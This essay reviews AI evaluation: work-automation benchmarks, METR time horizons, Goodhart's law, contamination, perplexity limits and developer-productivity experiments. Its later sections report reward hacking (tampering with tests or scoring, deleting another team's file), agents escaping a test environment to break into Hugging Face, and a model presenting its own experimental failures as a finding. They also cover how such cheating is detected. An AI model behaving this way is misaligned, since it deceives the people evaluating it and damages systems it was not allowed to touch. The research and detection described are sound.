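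Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work meets this standard.

Scale AI reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but most of that agreement comes from how rarely projects passed. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence that evaluators would pick out the same few successes. The low automation rates are still believable because many failures were obvious. About 46% of the failed projects were of poor quality (some were "child-like"), 36% were incomplete, and 18% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. Some projects had more than one of these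 faults.

The best agent at launch, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In July 2026 the developers announced a rate of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. That figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026). If the model had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

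The increase is far too large to be chance, but it reflects both better models and better elicitation. The first agents had one hour and up to $30 per project. In the July tests, they had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and more than 30 professional applications. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The Center for AI Safety set these limits to allow most projects to finish, so the larger budget may not explain much of Fable 5's lead.

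The new set-up also restores some of the feedback that tests usually remove. A second AI agent plays a demanding client. It opens the files, takes screenshots and sends the work back until it is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety says this improves results because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. A real client could help more by supplying facts that aren't in the brief. The freelancer's deliverable is also the version a client finally accepted. If that client asked for changes along the way, the test compares a person's last draft with work by an AI that never heard from the client.

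The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and still leaves out anything that needs physical labour, direct contact with a client, or a long wait for results, such as tutoring, customer service and improving a website's search ranking. The 15.8% figure therefore does not measure the share of all remote work that AI can automate.

The July tests also showed that automated grading can be unreliable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human one, about 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had accepted 8.3%. It mostly ranked the models correctly but greatly exaggerated the improvement. In a bathroom renovation project, GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D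 model, a flaw that a client who didn't check might not discover until construction began. To notice it, a judge has to open the model in the right program and look around, which AI agents are still bad at.

### Near parity on one benchmark, near zero on another

In autumn 2025, the best model came close to experts on GDPval, while the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A difference in models doesn't explain this gap, because GPT-5 was among the stronger models on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the freelance projects.

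Much of the gap comes from differences in the kind of work tested. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index favours animation, product design, architecture and music, because evaluators have to be able to judge a project by looking or listening. Models were generally weaker at these than at text. The few early successes fit this explanation, since they were mostly in writing reports, retrieving data, editing audio and generating images such as logos.

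The file formats added to the difficulty, because agents worked on a Linux desktop, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, and had to use less capable substitutes. In another set-up, the instructions steered agents towards a particular video generator, and Brand and Burnham point out that each agent's videos then had that generator's problems with legible text. These are failures of the set-up as much as of the models. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the developers had extended the time limit and installed more software, so the early set-up can't have been the main reason for the low scores.

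The evidence that length explains the difference between the two benchmarks' results is weak, even though tasks average 29 hours in one and seven in the other. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken a person, the models' success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is fairly quick for a skilled person, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. No model had more than 38 successes, so a moderate effect of length could easily go unnoticed, but a steep one would probably have shown up.

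The remaining difference is the standard for judging the work. Both standards count work that is at least as good as a professional's, but under the acceptance standard any serious fault can lead to rejection. Someone choosing between two reports may prefer the clearer one even if it lacks a table. An animation missing its last 20 seconds would be unacceptable to a client, however beautiful its colours. Projects with many files also have more places for a serious fault to occur.

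In *We tried to automate Epoch*, a later paper, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the criteria they would use for an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch's staff would have rejected or revised the result of every task. If a task had ten independent criteria and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, so complete successes should be more common, but the calculation shows how a model can meet most criteria on average and still rarely produce acceptable work.

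The Remote Labor Index is also stricter than many clients would be. A small business might pay $50 for an AI's animation that is a bit worse than the one a freelancer made for $600. The automation rate counts the AI's animation as a failure, so it can understate how often people would buy the AI's work at a lower price.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so any estimate of how much each contributes to the gap is partly guesswork. The kind of work and the acceptance standard seem to matter most, and the early set-up adds to both.

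### Short tasks in a messy office

The benchmark APEX-Agents provides another reason to doubt that length is the key. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take an expert about two hours on average. Even so, the best score in February 2026 was only 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The three benchmarks compare as follows, with scores from the same month:

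| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Origin of tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them | Freelancers' past projects |
| Files | Many irrelevant ones | Only what is needed | Only what is needed |
| Grader | AI model with a list of criteria | Experts | Experts |
| Best score | 30% | 74% | 4% |

Mercor, the company that created APEX-Agents, built a simulated office for each task, with applications, duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients. In one task, the model must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The folders contain the facts of the breach and articles on the law, but also material about another client and the privacy rules of other countries.

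Finding the right file in this mess is part of office work, but it may not be the only reason for the low score. Mercor also used language models to make the tasks harder during review, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how unrepresentative this made them. They suspect that the set-up held the models back too, since it offers 79 special tools, many of which only wrap ordinary programming tools that the models already know how to use. A law firm therefore can't tell from the 30% score how much of the difficulty it would find in its own files.

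### Useful without being a replacement

Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, mainly in assistants that carry out separate tasks. They don't think even a perfect score would mean AI could do these professions from start to finish. They compare the benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which covers a real but narrow part of programming.

They base their argument on what the tasks contain. In a GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment company might prepare a quote using an attached customer request and price list. On the job, the account manager may also need to know that the customer paid late last year, or that the company wants to stop selling one of the products. None of the three benchmarks places its tasks inside a company's wider policies and plans. The creators also removed private information, which tends to make the data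 tidier.

The difficulty of some tasks changes over time. More than half of GDPval's tasks require research on the live web, and about 5% are written as if at a date that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come. A model that attempts it later can look up what happened, which makes the task easier than it looks. Other tasks have become harder because web pages the model needs have disappeared.

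Brand and Burnham think that if models passed nearly all such tasks, professionals would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as many programmers already do. They base this forecast on reading the tasks, not on a measured relationship between benchmark scores and how people work. The prediction that scores and usefulness will rise together is plausible for research and writing, where the tasks look like work people already hand to assistants. Whether the predicted gap between the two remains depends on whether future models can gather the missing context themselves, which these benchmarks hardly test.

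### Time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured in human working time, so a model might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes.

METR first times skilled people on each task, or estimates how long they would need. It then runs the model on the tasks and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. In a simplified form, the curve is:

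```
odds of success = (H / t)^k
```

Here t is the human time for a task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds of success are even. If H is eight hours and k is 1, the odds of success are one to two (33%) on a 16-hour task and four to one (80%) on a two-hour task. The model's 80% horizon is therefore two hours.

In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

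The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR tended to give its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

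Lengthening tasks by the same factor may not always make them harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases.

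Scoring rules can matter even more. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted attempts it classified as cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, eWEEK reported in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR considers its test unreliable at such lengths.

Critics worry most about how people use the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that many who share it online imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion requires the link between human time and difficulty to hold outside software. The link did not hold in the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, and the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons for them. A 27-hour horizon is good evidence of how AI performs on well-specified software tasks, but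 it does not reliably indicate how AI would perform on a 27-hour architecture project.

### Judgment and research

METR's November update also included tasks without a checkable answer. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

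The first result may partly reflect missing context. A useful proposal has to take account of what METR needs and has already tried, and an outsider who knows neither would be at a disadvantage. The zero would also mean less if the researchers rejected most proposals from people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the weakness can lessen. The first result still shows that a model can do well on checkable tasks while its judgment is much weaker.

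This pattern probably results from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

An example from Epoch AI shows how poor judgment can spoil an experiment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but limited the text they could produce for their work so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have been suspicious of so many empty answers. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved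 judgment or picking up a style from examples. Given many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one.

The researchers reported failure on every task, but they had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove each task once a model masters it, the remaining tasks will always look unsolved.

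### Records from inside AI companies

AI companies can observe how agents perform on their own staff's work, which involves unclear requests and awkward systems. OpenAI published results of this kind in November 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The rate varies greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

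If agents succeed at about half of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on this work is probably near that range. METR's highest figure is about ten times longer. The comparison is rough because the models and the ways of estimating human time may differ, and staff choose which tasks to give to an agent.

At a success rate of 80%, the gap looks even wider. Figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply a horizon of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal data and nine in Google's. Horizons extrapolated from the same models' benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam concludes that popular charts badly overstate both what AI can do at work and how fast it is improving.

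The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. Naam compares the companies' data with extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not with METR's direct measurements, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. The growth comparison covers only June to October. Some tasks in real work may also be impossible, even for a person, for instance because the data doesn't exist. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it may manage only on very short tasks. Test creators normally remove impossible tasks, which makes a benchmark fairer to the model but means it doesn't test whether the model would recognise an impossible request and say so.

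## What happens to a proxy when it becomes a target

Benchmarks would have these weaknesses even if nobody cared about the results. Pressure to score well can also weaken the link between a proxy and the goal it stands for. AI companies advertise their scores, customers read them, and developers train models on tasks much like the ones in the tests.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, quotes Goodhart's remark that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, the money supply and prices may move together for years, then stop doing so when a central bank tries to control prices through the money supply. El-Mhamdi and Hoang quote the more familiar wording of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application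 to value alignment* (2024): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar conclusion about social statistics in the 1970s. Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. His example was school tests, which can show what pupils have learned under ordinary teaching but lose much of that value when teachers teach to the test. Campbell's law also predicts harm to the work itself, so a company that rewards programmers for the number of pull requests they open may get worse code as well as a misleading count.

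### Four mechanisms

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. A coding assistant's score depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as whether it happened to guess a function name that a test required. A buyer who picks the assistant with the top score will tend to get one that was lucky as well as skilled. In the simplest case:

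```
score = skill + noise
```

Suppose that skill and noise are independent, and that across models both follow the same bell curve with a mean of 0. A model picked for its score of 2 then has an expected skill of only 1. Neither part is more likely than the other to explain a high score, so on average each contributes half of it. If the two parts vary by different amounts, the formula is:

```
expected skill = score × variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of noise)
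```

If the noise had a quarter of the skill's variance, the same score of 2 would imply an expected skill of 1.6.

Selection on noise exaggerates the winner's lead, but the winner is still the best choice if all the scores are equally noisy. If they aren't, a model with a lower score can be the better choice. For example, a model that scored 1.5 on the less noisy test has an expected skill of 1.2, while one that scored 2 on the noisier test has an expected skill of 1. *Embedded Agency* describes selection on noise as seemingly the easiest mechanism to beat, because anyone who knows the amount of noise can correct for it. The correction matters more when there are many candidates. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model on 500 tasks, and each version has an 80% chance of solving each task, the best score will be about 83% on average through luck alone.

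Extremal Goodhart means pushing a proxy into a range where nobody has tested it. Suppose when people write code, changes with 20 tests have fewer bugs than changes with two. A company might then reward its coding agent for writing tests, and get 5,000 of them with every change. Most would be near-copies, and every later change would have to wait for them to run. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than selection on noise, because the proxy may track the goal well up to some point and then abruptly stop tracking it.

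In causal Goodhart, somebody changes the proxy without affecting the goal. Careful programmers tend to write both good code and detailed descriptions of their pull requests. If a company makes its agent write longer descriptions, the code stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which longer answers are often better because they contain more information. A model trained to score well with a grader that has learned to reward length will write longer answers that are no better.

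In adversarial Goodhart, an agent games the proxy. For example, a coding agent that has to make all the tests pass might tamper with the tests and leave the program broken. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this as unlikely in its experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies. It warns that its results might stop holding once models become strong enough. Evaluators now routinely measure how often models cheat.

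### Training on a score

Training a model to raise its score changes the model, whereas choosing a model by its score does not. Training reinforces whatever raised the score, whether that was skill or a quirk of the grader, so a model can learn to repeat a guess that was lucky once. The correction for noise then no longer works, because training has changed the noise since it was measured.

Agents are more likely to learn shortcuts that fool the grader when tasks are hard. Suppose an agent attempts a very hard task 10,000 times during training. Honest work succeeds once, and a shortcut that fools the grader succeeds ten times. Ten of the 11 rewarded attempts then reinforce the shortcut. On an easier task, where honest work succeeds 5,000 times, the same ten shortcuts would be only 0.2% of the rewarded attempts.

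El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed, and especially on how common very large gaps are. If a grader never gives more than a few undeserved points, a very high score still requires skill. But if a worthless answer can occasionally get full marks, the highest scores may come mostly from worthless answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which increasing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

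Training towards a proxy does no harm when an answer can pass only by achieving the goal. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a model that learns to satisfy the checker is learning to prove theorems. Similarly, a company that wants a program to run faster on its own data can reward an agent for the measured speed, as long as it also checks that the output is still correct.

The tests for most programming tasks check only part of the goal. Training models to pass them probably makes the models better at repairing software, but also better at writing changes that pass without being good. If a grader wrongly accepts even 1% of bad answers, and those answers share a feature that a model can learn, training with that grader will increase the rate.

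Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found signs that progress has been fastest where companies direct their training. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: Epoch's overall index, METR's time horizons and a combined maths index. These concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately tried to improve. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training had not focused on this kind of set-up. The evidence is thin because there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models arrived. The gains in programming and maths may still be real, but this pattern makes them a poor basis for predicting progress on work that is hard to check.

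### Models that had seen the answers

Contamination can raise a score even when no one is trying to cheat. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public code, which many companies use to train their models, so the fixes for those tasks can end up in the training data.

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, had memorized about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's number, description, tests and human-written fix. It then had 15 turns to question the other model, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. In the most serious cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much about the task, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

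All three models had memorised parts of some tasks. Gemini reproduced the old rule, the new rule and the line numbers of the change when given only the number of the Django username task described at the start. GPT-5.2 produced the fix for another Django task from a fragment of its description. Claude named the file and function changed in a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a programmer's comment from that fix word for word.

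A model can benefit from its memory without having memorised the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting with this name around version 4.1, the kind of change release notes record. The code it was working on predated that release, so the model was filling a gap in the description with knowledge of the project's future, which an engineer working on a company's private code can't have.

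Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by sensible guessing, and OpenAI didn't estimate how much contamination had added to any model's score. But differences of a few points between leading models could easily come from how much benchmark material happened to be in each model's training data.

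### What the defences cost

The easiest defence is to help developers keep public tasks out of training data. Benchmark creators can put the tasks behind a password or add a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove every file containing it. The string works only if developers filter their data for it, and it doesn't catch a web page that discusses the same bug without including the string.

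Private tasks give stronger protection, but outsiders can't inspect them. Independent engineers found many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro only because they could read the tests. A private benchmark might have just as many faults, and its users would have to trust the people who run it.

Evaluators can also use fresh tasks, such as bugs that people reported after a model's training ended, but they then have to find and check new tasks for every generation of models. Scores from different years are not directly comparable, because this year's bugs may be harder than last year's. Fresh tasks are therefore better for ranking current models than for tracking long-term progress.

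Professionals write authored tasks specially for the benchmark, so the answers aren't already online. They require more expert time than any other kind of task. Completing every GDPval task once would take experts about 9,200 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person. If the creators publish the tasks, they have to write new ones once models have trained on them.

SWE-Bench Pro shows that partial protection can help. When OpenAI questioned models about its tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But none of these defences stops a company from training on thousands of similar tasks. Whether such training is a problem depends on how much of the real-world goal the tasks cover.

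### How often agents cheat

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes a task's checks in a way that defeats the task's purpose. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published reward hacking rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. A model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data.

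Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table shows some cheating rates, including three from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
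|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck, but the two OpenAI models probably differ by a handful of runs. The rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios and may be quite different on another benchmark or in an office.

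How often a model cheats also depends partly on its instructions and on what it sees its teammates do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. An evaluator who tests agents one at a time may therefore underestimate how often they would cheat in a team.

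A pass normally counts as evidence of skill because a model with the skill is more likely to pass than a model without it. If a shortcut works equally well for both, a pass obtained that way is not evidence of skill. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks but cheats on 20 of those 80. It might have been able to solve all 20 honestly, or none, so its honest score would be between 60% and 80%. Counting the cheats as failures gives 60%, which is a safe estimate for a company deciding whether to rely on the model but could mislead a safety team trying to rule out an ability. The range can be much wider, as with METR's two time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ by a factor of more than 20.

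Sometimes cheating is evidence of a skill. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Any answers they found would have made their score meaningless, but the break-in showed that they could hack a real company.

Evaluators also miss some cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses a language model to read the records of each run and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent has used one. This makes the count more trustworthy, but only for the planted shortcuts.

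### Perplexity, from yardstick to limit

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in late 2026 about whether perplexity, a good research measure, would also make a good limit on AI development. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text ("token") after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, the "loss". A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of about 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

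OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss on internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 by the time models began solving open problems in mathematics.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published these measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea eight days later. They didn't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026)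 points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them, loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can change the measured loss through their choice of training and test format, and a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

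The figures support the first objection. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

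Setting a limit on perplexity also reverses the usual incentive, because a company close to the limit wants its model to look less capable, whereas a company reporting a benchmark score wants it to look as capable as possible. Making a score worse is usually easier than making it better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable.

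Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a total loss of 900, or 0.9 per token. If another company's model splits the same passage into 1,300 tokens and has the same total loss, its loss per token is 0.69, which is within the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, but each company also tests on its own private code, so for now outsiders can compare only the trends.

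Manheim, who helped define the four mechanisms, thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives unless a developer deliberately sabotages it. But in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he calls any limit that covers only pretraining fundamentally insufficient. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome such a limit. They expect people to notice the most blatant gaming, and companies could then improve the standard, but catching subtler tricks would take skilled auditors who can read the training code and data. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Neither OpenAI post names anyone to do the checking.

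## From completed tasks to productivity and value

A model can complete a task honestly and well without increasing the output of the company that uses it. Suppose the programmers on a team write ten changes a week, and their senior colleagues have time to review ten. With AI, the programmers write twenty. The reviewers still get through ten, so the team merges no more than before, and the queue grows by ten a week. If AI-written changes take longer to check, the team merges fewer.

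The gain from faster coding can also be lost in other parts of the work. Somebody has to make each change work with what everyone else altered that week, and faster coding doesn't shorten the wait for a manager's decision or a customer's test data. The gain depends on demand too. A firm that sells payroll software to 500 customers may not attract more by adding features twice as fast, though it could save money by employing fewer programmers.

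### Speed, volume, quality and value

"Productivity" can mean at least four things. Speed is how quickly people finish a given task, and volume is how much they produce, for example in lines of code or merged pull requests. Quality covers whether the code works and how easily others can maintain it. Value is what the work is worth to the people who pay for it or use it.

METR (2026) defines three measures of what AI adds, or "uplift". Uplift on old tasks compares how long people's pre-AI tasks take with and without AI. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the tasks people choose once they have AI. Uplift in value compares what people's work is worth before and after they have AI, whichever tasks they do.

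The three measures of uplift can differ a lot for the same person. Suppose a researcher's usual 40 hours of analysis take 32 hours with AI, an uplift of 1.25 on old tasks. The researcher spends the eight spare hours building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would take 120 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 120/40, or 3. But nobody would have spent 80 hours on that dashboard, because it is worth only as much as 12 hours of the usual analysis. The week's work is therefore worth 52 hours of the usual analysis, and the uplift in value is 52/40, or 1.3.

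This researcher would probably say that AI makes them "three times" faster. In a separate note, METR (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code to estimate that AI made the tasks they used it for about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The note's author believes their actual productivity gain was much smaller.

### An experiment from early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first randomised experiment on AI and programming speed. Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helped. In one that the paper cites, developers using AI were 56% faster at writing a simple web server that passed a set of automatic tests. That is a proxy task, and models have probably seen many similar programs in training.

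In METR's experiment, sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools at the time. The developers reported how long they worked on each task, including any revisions a reviewer asked for.

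Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks matched the actual times fairly closely (a correlation of about 0.6), but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

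Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went into writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing the results, even though developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the setting also contributed to the slowdown. The projects had more than a million lines of code on average and many unwritten conventions, and the developers knew them so well that AI had little to add.

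The choice of outcome also mattered. The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. When they had AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected the work to take. A study that measured productivity in lines of code might have reported a large gain, even though the developers were slower with AI.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. It was measured with 16 developers and models that are long obsolete, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might well speed up people who work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The developers' beliefs about their own speed were off by 39 percentage points, which is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. However, more than half of them had never used Cursor before, and people may judge the effect of a familiar tool more accurately.

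### The follow-up

In February, METR (2026) published a second experiment covering 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero.

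The true speed-up was probably larger, because the experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

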